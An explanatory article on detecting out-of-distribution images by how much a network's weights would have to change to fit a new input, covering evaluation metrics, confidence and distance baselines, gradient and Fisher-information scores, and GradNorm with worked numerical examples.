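# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by how much effort a network needs to fit a new data point

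## The detection problem and the idea of measuring effort

A neural network trained to sort images into classes assigns one of those classes to every image. One trained on cats and dogs will label even a picture of a pizza as a cat or a dog, an example from the doctoral thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026). Out-of-distribution detection is the task of flagging such inputs so that a person or a fallback system can deal with them. How much a missed input matters depends on the use. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) mention a diagnostic system that mistakes an unknown disease for a known one, and a self-driving car that ought to hand control to a human when it meets an unknown situation.

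Most detectors use a trained network's output or its internal representation of the input. Some researchers have instead tried to measure how much the network would have to change to fit the new input. It should need little change for data like its training data, and more for anything else. Expressing this idea as a number requires several choices.

Several related tasks have similar names. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes open-set recognition as training on some of a dataset's classes and testing on all of them, which is close to out-of-distribution detection. Misclassification detection is less similar because it looks for wrong answers on familiar kinds of input. A measure of effort may well respond to those errors too, since a familiar image that the network gets wrong is also hard to fit.

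### What counts as out-of-distribution

*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) defines the problem using two different probability distributions over images, P and Q. The training images come from P. The test images come from a mixture of P and Q, and the detector must decide which distribution each one came from. An image from P is in-distribution (ID), and an image from Q is out-of-distribution (OOD).

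If P and Q overlap, some images could have come from either, so there is no right answer for them. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, rules this out by counting Q as OOD only if practically all of its probability lies in regions where P has practically none. It applies this definition to pairs of image and label. For example, a photograph of a car with the label "car" has zero probability under a dataset of labelled animals.

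A test image can differ from the training data because it shows a new class (semantic shift) or because it shows a known class with a changed appearance (covariate shift). *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives noise, typed instead of handwritten characters, and cartoons instead of photographs as examples of covariate shift. The old label stays correct in all of these, whereas the network has no correct label to give a new class. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) found that researchers agreed on calling new classes OOD but disagreed about changed appearance. Some dropped such images from their tests, and others counted them as OOD. Zhang and colleagues count them as ID because they think a network should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. That is a judgement about what users want from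 a classifier, and a measure of effort may not match it, since the network may need as much adjustment to fit a blurry dog as to fit an unfamiliar animal in sharp focus.

Benchmarks divide OOD inputs into near-OOD, which closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD, which clearly differ from it. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues use other photographs of objects (CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet) as near-OOD, and digits, textures and scenes as far-OOD. Because separate datasets can share content, they had to remove 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes.

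ImageNet's thousand classes cover so much that it is hard to judge which other datasets resemble it, so Zhang and colleagues separated near-OOD from far-OOD sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. Detectors therefore score low on the near-OOD sets partly because low scores are what put those sets in that group. Other researchers divide the sets differently. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) lists OpenImage-O as near-OOD to ImageNet, while Zhang and colleagues list it as far-OOD.

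### Scores, thresholds and two measures of success

A detector assigns each input a score and compares it with a threshold. Confidence scores are high for ID inputs, while effort scores are supposed to be high for OOD inputs. Flipping the sign of the score converts one convention into the other.

Suppose a detector gives twenty ID inputs the effort scores 1, 2, 3, …, 20, and five OOD inputs the scores 12.5, 18.5, 21, 25 and 30.

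FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Here the threshold must accept nineteen of the twenty ID inputs, so it is 19. Two of the five OOD inputs score below 19 (12.5 and 18.5), so the detector accepts them as ID and FPR95 is 40%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, explain it as the probability that a detector ranks a randomly drawn OOD input above a randomly drawn ID input. The example has 20 ID inputs and 5 OOD inputs, which form 100 pairs. The OOD input at 12.5 outranks twelve ID inputs, the one at 18.5 outranks eighteen, and the other three outrank all twenty, so 12 + 18 + 60 = 90 pairs are ordered correctly and the AUROC is 0.90. Random guessing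 gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that the score is informative but tends to rank ID inputs above OOD inputs.

So a detector with a seemingly good AUROC of 0.90 can still miss 40% of OOD inputs. Neither figure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. If ten inputs in a thousand are OOD, this detector correctly flags about six of them and wrongly flags about fifty ID inputs, so only about one alarm in nine is correct.

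"False positive rate" can mean different things depending on which class a paper calls positive. Liang and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, and their false positive rate is the FPR95 just defined. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", read literally, is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

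### Confidence, distance and density

The usual points of comparison for any new detector are scores based on the network's confidence and scores based on distance or density. For an input $x$, a classifier with $C$ classes computes one number per class, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

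Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the largest of these as a baseline score, the maximum softmax probability:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$$

A classifier's confidence can be a misleading guide to whether an input is familiar, because it reflects doubt about which known class to choose, and an unknown object may share enough features with one class to be assigned to it confidently. In one test, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise a mean confidence of 91%. The AUROC for separating that noise from real digits was still 0.90, because real digits tended to receive even higher confidence.

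Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the maximum probability with the energy, in which a lower value indicates a more familiar input:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{f_k(x)}$$

The maximum softmax probability and the energy are closely related, since $\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = E(x) + \max_k f_k(x)$. Adding the same constant to every logit shifts the energy but leaves the softmax unchanged, so the energy retains information about the overall size of the logits that the softmax discards. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image and a photographed house number from the SVHN dataset have nearly identical softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies are −11.19 and −7.11. Energy still fails whenever an unknown object produces large logits.

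Their 2020 results also show how far the two measures of success can diverge. For a CIFAR-10 network, averaged over six OOD datasets, energy lowered FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%, while AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919. On SVHN, FPR95 improved from 48.5% to 35.6% even though AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.910.

Distance scores use the penultimate features $h(x)$, the vector that the last linear layer receives. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean $\mu_c$ of these features for each training class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes together. Their score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

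$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \; -(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. Up to constants, the score is the log-density of a Gaussian centered on the nearest class mean, so distance and density are equivalent here. The score can fail because a network learns only the features that separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537.

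A density score proper comes from a generative model, a network trained to assign a probability density $p_\theta(x)$ to whole images, with no classes involved:

$$S_{\text{lik}}(x) = \log p_\theta(x)$$

Using a deep generative model's likelihoods to detect out-of-distribution inputs can fail because the model sometimes gives images from a different dataset a higher likelihood than images like its training data. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) therefore urged caution about using these models on unfamiliar inputs.

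### Loss, gradient and a single step

A network's behaviour depends on its weights (or parameters), a long list of numbers written $\theta$. Training adjusts them to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the network fits an example. For classification the usual loss on an input $x$ with label $y$ is the negative log-probability of the label:

$$L(\theta; x, y) = -\log p_y(x)$$

A label with probability 0.9 costs about 0.1, and one with probability 0.01 costs about 4.6.

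The parameter gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, where $\eta$ is a small positive number called the learning rate:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta; x, y)$$

A gradient descent step on an example, with learning rate $\eta$, moves the weights by a distance of $\eta \lVert \nabla_\theta L \rVert$ and, if $\eta$ is small enough, lowers the loss on that example by about $\eta \lVert \nabla_\theta L \rVert^2$. When the gradient is large, the weights therefore move far and the loss initially falls fast.

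The formula for the gradient shows where its length comes from. In terms of the logits, and in line with the derivation by Liu and colleagues, it is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_\theta f_y + \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \,\nabla_\theta f_j$$

The step raises the logit of the labelled class in proportion to the total probability the network gives the other classes, and lowers each other logit in proportion to that class's own probability. When the network already gives the label a probability near 1, those probabilities are all near zero, so the step changes very little.

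For example, suppose a classifier has one weight $w$ and gives class A the probability $1/(1+e^{-wx})$. With $w = 2$ and $x = 1$, class A receives 0.88 and class B 0.12. If the label is A, the loss is 0.13, the gradient is −0.12, and a step with learning rate $\eta = 0.5$ moves the weight from 2 to 2.06. If the label is B, the loss is 2.13, the gradient is 0.88, and a step with the same learning rate moves the weight from 2 to 1.56. The input and the network are the same in both cases, but label B produces a step more than seven times as long.

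Some detectors use a different gradient, the one with respect to the input's pixels. Liang and colleagues use it to alter each image slightly before scoring. That gradient describes a change to the image, whereas effort here concerns changes to the network.

### The feature-extraction hypothesis

Most layers of a deep network turn raw pixels into features, and the last layer turns features into classes. The feature layers already work well for familiar inputs, so fitting another one should take only a small adjustment. If an input requires a large adjustment, the existing features presumably do not suit it, which suggests that it is a new kind of input.

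Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, built a detector on this intuition. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, summarized it as what they call the feature-extraction hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, we can infer that an input $\tilde{x}$ is novel if learning the point $(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y})$ "requires a large change in a well-trained network". They reason that most of a deep network extracts features, and that this part can be assumed to work well already on in-distribution inputs.

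The premise is about an input and its label together, but the conclusion is about the input alone. An ordinary cat labeled "dog" also requires a large change, so the inference is safe only if the label is right or the detector cancels the label's influence. The hypothesis is also only that a large change implies a novel input. A useful detector needs the converse as well, that novel inputs require large changes. If the cat-and-dog network gives the pizza a 99% probability of being a cat, and the detector takes "cat" as the label, the gradient will tend to be tiny even though the pizza is novel.

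The reasoning also assumes that the change reaches the feature layers. If only the last layer carried the useful signal, a large gradient would not be evidence that the features were inadequate. Igoe and colleagues compared gradients of the whole network with gradients of the last layer and rejected the hypothesis as an explanation for why gradient detectors work.

Effort may still add information. When a dog and a cat produce the same penultimate features, as nearly happens in the experiment by Li and colleagues, every score computed from those features or from the logits is the same for both. But the gradients of earlier weights also depend on activations in earlier layers, where the two inputs may still differ. Only experiments can show whether this difference is large enough to use and whether it tracks novelty.

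### No label, and several meanings of effort

Test inputs come without labels, and a loss and its gradient can't be computed without a target. Every method in this family therefore has to choose a stand-in label or combine several. It can use the class that the network predicts, average over all classes, or use a uniform distribution over the classes as the target. Lee and AlRegib constructed "confounding labels" unlike any used in training, and *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023) describes versions that mark several classes at once or none.

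The choice of target can reverse the direction of the score. In the one-weight example, a target of 50% for each class gives a gradient of 0.38 when the network assigns class A a probability of 0.88, and a gradient of zero when it assigns both classes 50%. The more confident prediction therefore requires the larger change. GradNorm, a later detector, uses this effect and scores inputs with larger gradients as more likely to be ID.

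"Effort" is also ambiguous. Write $\theta$ for the trained weights and $\theta_{x,y}$ for the weights after refitting on the training data plus the new point $(x, y)$. The word can then mean at least four quantities:

- The size of the first step, $\lVert \nabla_\theta L(\theta; x, y) \rVert$. It takes one gradient computation and describes only the slope at the present weights.
- The gain after refitting, $L(\theta; x, y) - L(\theta_{x,y}; x, y)$, or how much better the network fits the point once it has learned from it.
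- The distance the weights move, $\lVert \theta_{x,y} - \theta \rVert$.
- The freedom to fit any label. Refit once for each possible label, record the probability that each refitted network gives to its own label, and add these up. With exact refitting the sum lies between 1 and the number of classes $C$. Near 1, the training data have settled the answer; near $C$, the network can accommodate any label at all.

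These measures of effort can disagree even in the simplest case. Suppose the loss on each of two inputs is a parabola in a single weight, with slope 1 at the weight's current value. The first parabola has a second derivative of 10, so its minimum is 0.1 away and reaching it lowers the loss by 0.05. The second has a second derivative of 0.1, so its minimum is 10 away and reaching it lowers the loss by 5. The first step is the same size for both inputs, but the distance and the reduction in loss are each a hundred times larger for the second.

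Freedom to fit differs from the other three meanings because high freedom makes fitting easy. A large network usually has many directions in which its weights can move without changing its outputs on the training data. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* bases its measure of uncertainty on these directions. If moving the weights along them changes the output on a new input, the training data did not determine that output. The input is novel in that sense, yet the network could learn any label for it with little change to its outputs on the training data. Under this meaning, novel inputs are too easy to fit, whereas under the feature-extraction hypothesis they require a large change to the network.

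The four measures also differ in how much computation they need. Computing a first gradient step takes one backward pass through the network. Refitting the network under every possible label takes one training run per label, which for ImageNet is a thousand runs per test image, unless the refitting is approximated.

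## The size of the first update, and which label to fit

The size of the first gradient step depends on the stand-in label. *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information* (Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk, 2018) used the class the network predicts, and measured the gradient either layer by layer or over the whole network. With that label, a confident network barely needs to change, as with the pizza labeled "cat". Lee and AlRegib tried to avoid this by using a label that fits no image.

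### A label that fits no image

*Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* uses the example of a network that has learned to recognize dogs and horses and must now fit the new label "car" to an image. If the image shows a dog, the network only has to connect its existing features to the new label. The feature-extraction hypothesis implies that an unfamiliar image requires a larger change. The label is equally wrong for every image, so any difference in the size of the change should come from the image.

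The method has four steps:

1. Run the image through the trained network to get the logits $f_1, \dots, f_C$.
2. Set the label to a vector of $C$ ones, as if the image belonged to every class at once, and compute the binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.
3. Compute the gradient of this loss without updating the network. For each set of parameters (the weights or the biases of one layer), record the squared length of its gradient.
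4. Give the resulting list of numbers to a second, much smaller network with two fully connected layers, which classifies the image as ID or OOD.

With a label of all ones, and with $\hat y_i$ as the predicted probability for class $i$, the loss is

$$J = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \log \hat y_i$$

Binary cross-entropy normally computes each $\hat y_i$ from that class's logit alone, as $1/(1+e^{-f_i})$. The gradient is then

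$$\nabla_\theta J = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} (1-\hat y_i)\,\nabla_\theta f_i$$

A step against this gradient raises every logit, most of all for classes to which the network assigns a low probability. When the network confidently classifies an image as a cat, almost every other class has a low probability, so the gradient stays large even when confidence is high. Igoe and colleagues instead describe the target as a uniform distribution over the classes. The two losses are the same only if the $\hat y_i$ come from a softmax. With a uniform target, the gradient is zero once all the logits are equal, whereas with the all-ones label it approaches zero only as all of them become large.

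As a first check, Lee and AlRegib trained an 18-layer network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and measured its gradients on digits, house numbers and ordinary photographs. The gradients were smallest for the digits, more clearly in some layers than in others. The losses for the three kinds of image overlapped, so the gradients contained information that the loss did not.

Digits are easy to tell from photographs, however. A later paper from the same group, *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis*, repeated the measurement with networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the gap narrowed as the training data became more varied. The paper attributes this to the richer features a network learns from varied data, which it can use to approximate unfamiliar images. But the ImageNet network classified only 32% of its test images correctly, so poor training could also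 explain the narrow gap.

### Results on image datasets

In the 2020 experiments, Lee and AlRegib compared their detector with the maximum softmax probability and with a version of the Mahalanobis score that combines scores from several layers and adjusts each image before scoring. LSUN is a dataset of scene photographs. The table gives AUROC.

| Training data | OOD data | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis | Gradient detector |
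|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.883 | 0.971 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.901 | 0.997 | 0.932 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.928 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.815 | 0.951 | 0.998 |
| SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | 0.837 | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 0.829 | 0.995 | 0.999 |

The one clear loss is on Tiny ImageNet with a CIFAR-10 network, where the OOD images look most like the training data.

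The 2023 paper tested this weakness further by adding CIFAR-100, a near-OOD dataset. The gradient detector did worse on it than the simplest baseline, the maximum softmax probability, even though the detector had trained on CIFAR-100 examples. For a CIFAR-10 network of the same 18-layer type, the detector's AUROC was 0.858, against 0.877 for the baseline. For a DenseNet, the gap was wider, at 0.821 against 0.879.

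*Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* also used remade ("fixed") versions of the resized LSUN and ImageNet images. On these, AUROC for the 18-layer CIFAR-10 network fell from 0.999 to 0.922 for LSUN and from 0.969 to 0.890 for ImageNet. Both versions show the same kinds of scenes and objects, so the higher scores on the original versions probably came partly from how those images had been prepared. The gradient detector still had the highest AUROC in 17 of the paper's 24 combinations of network, training set and OOD set.

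Lee and AlRegib also trained the detector to separate clean images from corrupted copies. On CIFAR-10-C, which applies blur, noise, snow and other corruptions to CIFAR-10 photographs, its AUROC was above 0.99 for every corruption they reported, even at the mildest of five levels. On CURE-TSR, a set of traffic sign images, its AUROC was 0.502 for the mildest noise and 0.948 for the most severe. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, slightly blurred photographs are ID, so flagging them would be an error.

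### Training the detector on OOD images

The high scores come from a small second network whose training data included gradients from the OOD dataset. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, object that such a classifier can overfit to the test data, and that in practice nobody knows in advance which OOD inputs will arrive. The second network may learn how images of house numbers affect the gradients of a CIFAR-10 classifier without learning anything about unfamiliar images in general.

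An experiment on adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a network misclassify them, supports this worry. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* trained the detector on one type of attack and tested it on others. AUROC was above 0.90 on most of them. On the "semantic" attack, which turns a photograph into its negative, it was about 0.61, compared with 0.90 when the detector was trained on that attack.

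Huang and colleagues retrained Lee and AlRegib's detector with uniform random noise in place of the OOD images. They tested it on a network trained on ImageNet, using four OOD datasets: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures. The retrained detector had an average FPR95 of 70.15% and an AUROC of 0.783. Their own method, GradNorm, which uses gradient size directly and needs no second network, had an average FPR95 of 54.70% and an AUROC of 0.863.

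The noise-trained detector did better than GradNorm on Textures, with an FPR95 of 43% against 61%. It probably had an advantage there because textures resemble random noise more than photographs of animals or buildings do. On Places, its FPR95 was 88%. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the choice of noise as the substitute for OOD examples, and it does not show how well the all-ones gradient would perform as a score by itself. The results also show how much the method depends on suitable OOD examples. With noise in their place, its average AUROC was slightly below the 0.793 of the maximum softmax probability on the same network.

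### What each stand-in label measures

The choice of label matters more without a second network to interpret the gradients. The table shows how the gradient's size varies with the label for the one-weight classifier from the previous section, both when it assigns class A a probability of 88% and when it assigns each class 50%.

| Stand-in label | What the gradient measures | At 88% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
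| The predicted class | The change needed to become certain of the present answer | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Every class in turn, with the sizes averaged | The change needed to accept an arbitrary answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A uniform distribution | The change needed to become undecided | 0.38 | 0 |
| Labels drawn from the network's own prediction, with the sizes averaged | The change to expect if the network's probabilities were correct | 0.21 | 0.50 |

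Averaging over every class gives 0.50 in both cases. As the network becomes more confident, the error for one label falls and the error for the other rises by the same amount. Any information left in this score comes from the other factor in the gradient, which here is the size of the input.

The order of operations matters too. If labels come from the network's own prediction and one averages the gradient vectors before measuring their length, the result is always zero:

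$$\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \nabla_\theta \log p_c = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \nabla_\theta p_c = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Igoe and colleagues nevertheless report an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.74 for this score. The score's exact value is the same for every input, so the result must come from rounding errors or from a computation that differs from the formula.

Their other results compare labels without a trained detector. They tested networks trained on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, treated each of the other two datasets as OOD, and averaged the AUROC over the six combinations. When the score was the sum of the absolute values of the gradients of all the weights, the AUROC was 0.825 using every class in turn as the label, 0.892 using a uniform target, and 0.926 using labels drawn from the network's own prediction. Two scores computed from the output probabilities alone did slightly better, at 0.933 and 0.935.

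That comparison did not include the predicted class as a label, but Huang and colleagues tested it on ImageNet. Gradients were smaller for ID images than for OOD images, as expected given that training reduces the loss, but the two groups overlapped heavily. On SUN, FPR95 was 48 points higher with the predicted class than with a uniform target.

Most of these differences disappear when a second network is trained as the detector. In *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis*, replacing the all-ones label with the predicted class lowered AUROC from 0.999 to 0.998 on SVHN and from 0.969 to 0.951 on ImageNet. The second network is trained on examples of both groups, so it can learn whichever direction the difference takes, whereas a fixed score needs the correct direction to be chosen in advance.

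### The Fisher information

Drawing labels from the network's own prediction also leads to the Fisher information, a standard quantity in statistics that measures how sensitive a model's distribution is to its parameters. For a single input, write $g_c = \nabla_\theta \log p_c(x)$. The Fisher information matrix is

$$F(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c(x)\, g_c g_c^\top$$

Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is a natural measure of its overall size. The $i$-th diagonal entry of $g_c g_c^\top$ is the square of the $i$-th entry of $g_c$, so the trace of $g_c g_c^\top$ is $\lVert g_c \rVert^2$. The loss for label $c$ is $-\log p_c$, whose gradient is $-g_c$ and has the same length. Therefore

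$$\operatorname{tr} F(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c(x) \lVert g_c \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p(x)} \left[ \lVert \nabla_\theta L(\theta; x, Y) \rVert^2 \right]$$

The trace is the expected squared length of the gradient when the label is sampled from the network's predicted probabilities. In the one-weight example it is $0.88 \times 0.12^2 + 0.12 \times 0.88^2$, or about 0.11, and it rises to 0.25 when the two labels are equally probable. As an OOD score, the trace had an average AUROC of 0.921 in the comparison by Igoe and colleagues.

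For the weights of the last layer, the trace has a simple form. The gradient for label $c$ is the product of the penultimate features $h$ and the error in the probabilities, and averaging its squared length gives

$$\operatorname{tr} F_{\text{last}}(x) = \lVert h(x) \rVert^2 \left(1 - \sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c(x)^2\right)$$

The second factor measures uncertainty and tends to be higher for OOD inputs. The first tends to be higher for ID inputs, as Huang and colleagues found on ImageNet, so the two factors work against each other. This may explain a failure whose cause Igoe and colleagues describe as unclear. Their own-prediction score has the same form, with absolute values in place of squares, and its AUROC on ImageNet was only 0.694, compared with 0.799 for the uncertainty factor alone.

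The formula also implies that when the label comes from the network's own prediction, last-layer gradients approach zero for any input the network is certain about, including an unfamiliar one. The gradient stays large for a familiar but ambiguous image. This limits a claim in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Network* (2024), which scores inputs by an expected gradient norm and argues that gradients often approach zero for in-distribution data.

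A second interpretation of the Fisher matrix concerns the network's output. If the weights move a small distance $\varepsilon$ along a direction $v$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the predicted distribution changes, is

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta+\varepsilon v}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\, v^\top F(x)\, v + O(\varepsilon^3)$$

In *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information*, Martin and Elster (2019) took $v$ to be one training step towards the predicted class. Half of $v^\top F v$ then approximates how much that step would change the network's output on the input, whereas the gradient norm measures the step's length.

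Even a small network has about a million weights, so the full matrix would have about $10^{12}$ entries. The trace needs only one gradient per class, and Martin and Elster reduced the number of gradients further by merging all the classes except the predicted one. On MNIST digits they had altered to mislead the network, the trace had an AUROC of 0.94, and two scores based on a single direction had 0.92 and 0.93.

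### Altered inputs and incomplete training sets

Martin and Elster (2020), in *Detecting unusual input to neural networks*, applied the same approach to inputs that differ from the training data for other reasons. Their score, the Fisher form, is not the trace. It uses a single direction, the one that reduces the entropy $H$ of the prediction fastest:

$$\mathcal{F}(x) = v^\top F(x)\, v = \sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \left(v^\top g_c\right)^2, \qquad v = -\nabla_\theta H(x), \qquad H(x) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log p_c$$

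Moving the weights along $v$ makes the network more certain of its current prediction. The score is high when a small step along $v$ would change the output a lot, and falls to zero when the network is completely certain. The score is also zero when the network gives all classes equal probability, because entropy is then at its maximum and its gradient vanishes. So a maximally uncertain input would look normal.

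Martin and Elster compared the Fisher form with three scores based on entropy. One used a single network, another averaged repeated predictions from a network with random parts switched off (dropout), and the third averaged the predictions of five separately trained networks (a deep ensemble). Their main tests changed the appearance of familiar classes or left part of the data out of training, but none used new classes.

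The first test used a network trained to sort photographs into six kinds of scene, such as streets, forests and seas. Inverting the green color channel of the photographs lowered its accuracy from about 80% to 30%. For detecting the altered photographs, the Fisher form, which uses only one trained network, and the ensemble both had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for dropout and 0.63 for the entropy of one network.

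They also added increasing amounts of noise to one street photograph. All the scores rose at first, and the Fisher form was the highest around the point where the network began to misclassify the image. With more noise, the network became almost completely certain of its wrong answer, and every score fell towards zero.

To test the scores with incomplete training data, Martin and Elster split records of credit card transactions, some of them fraudulent, by the value of the main variable and trained a network on one side of the split. Its accuracy was 95% on that side and 79% on the other. The Fisher form and the ensemble detected records from the unseen side with an AUROC of about 0.70, a modest improvement on the weak 0.63 of the other two scores.

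The largest difference came from pictures of cats and dogs. Martin and Elster used a generative network to find a feature that varies strongly among dog pictures, which roughly matched background brightness. They left the darker half of the dog pictures out of training. The classifier was about 80% accurate on images like those it had trained on, but only 1% accurate on the dark dogs, almost all of which it labeled as cats. All three entropy scores had an AUROC below 0.5, meaning that the dark dogs tended to score as more normal than the training images. The Fisher form's AUROC stayed well above 0.5 for much of training.

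After about 15 passes through the training data, its AUROC began to fall as well. By the twentieth, the network gave its answers on the dark dogs an average probability of about 99%, and near-certain probabilities push the Fisher form towards zero. Martin and Elster therefore examined individual images after the eighth pass, before the decline. A developer who had left out dark dogs by accident could not choose that point, because doing so requires knowing how the score performs on them. The decline began roughly when accuracy was leveling off, so a developer who stopped training once accuracy was stable could easily stop too late.

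## GradNorm and what its gradient measures

In GradNorm, a score by Huang and colleagues, a large gradient is a sign of a familiar input. The score works best when it uses only the gradient of the last layer's weights. This gradient has a short exact formula, so we can see which properties of an input raise or lower the score.

### Deriving the score

The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution $u$, which gives each of the $C$ classes a probability of $1/C$, and the network's prediction $p$:

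$$\mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, p) = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C} \log p_k - \log C$$

The term $\log C$ does not depend on the weights, so the gradient is the average of the ordinary loss gradients for all $C$ labels. Before applying the softmax, one can divide the logits by a temperature $T$, where a higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. The score then follows in three steps:

1. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit $f_k$ is $\frac{1}{T}\left(p_k - \frac{1}{C}\right)$. A training step would therefore lower the logits of classes with an above-average probability and raise the others.
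2. The last layer multiplies each penultimate feature $h_i$ by a weight $W_{ik}$ and adds the results to get $f_k$. The derivative with respect to that weight is $\frac{1}{T}\, h_i \left(p_k - \frac{1}{C}\right)$.
3. The L1 norm of the gradient is the sum of the absolute values of these derivatives. Each one is a product of a feature and a probability error, so the sum splits into two factors:

$$S_{\text{GN}}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\, \lVert h(x) \rVert_1 \sum_{k=1}^{C} \left| \frac{1}{C} - p_k(x) \right|$$

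The feature factor $\lVert h \rVert_1$ is the total size of the penultimate features. The output factor, the sum on the right, measures how far the prediction is from uniform. It is zero when all classes are equally probable and reaches its maximum, $2(1 - 1/C)$, when the network assigns all probability to one class. Igoe and colleagues pointed out that half of this sum is the total variation distance, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Both factors are available after the forward pass, so computing the score requires no backward pass.

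Training makes the network confident about familiar images, so the output factor tends to be high for them. This is why a larger gradient indicates a familiar image in GradNorm but an unfamiliar one under the feature-extraction hypothesis.

*T2FNorm* (2023) offers a reason why the feature factor would be smaller for unfamiliar images. Many networks use rectified linear units, which output zero unless a pattern they have learned is present, and unfamiliar images contain fewer such patterns. *DAVIS* (2026) found that the mean, standard deviation and maximum of the activations were all higher for ID images in most feature dimensions.

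OOD images don't always have smaller features, though. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) found that OOD images strongly activated the last block of an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. The size of the activations one block earlier separated OOD images from CIFAR-10 images much better. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that natural OOD images, such as those in the NINCO dataset, tended to have larger features than ImageNet images. On data like these, the feature factor makes OOD images look more familiar.

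### An example with three classes

Suppose a three-class network processes two inputs at $T = 1$. Input A has $\lVert h \rVert_1 = 3.5$ and $p = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05)$. Input B has $\lVert h \rVert_1 = 2$ and $p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$.

With the uniform target, the output factor for A is $0.567 + 0.283 + 0.283 = 1.133$, and the score is $3.5 \times 1.133 = 3.97$. For B, the output factor is $0.167 + 0.033 + 0.133 = 0.333$, and the score is 0.67.

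If the target is the predicted class instead, the absolute errors add up to $2(1 - p_{\max})$, where $p_{\max}$ is the largest probability. This gives $3.5 \times 0.2 = 0.7$ for A and $2 \times 1 = 2.0$ for B.

| Stand-in label | Input A | Input B | Input with the larger gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform distribution | 3.97 | 0.67 | A |
| Predicted class | 0.7 | 2.0 | B |

The order reverses, as it did with the one-weight classifier, even though the network and the inputs are the same. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021) uses the predicted class, so it interprets a large gradient as uncertainty, on the grounds that a well-trained network should need little change if its prediction is correct.

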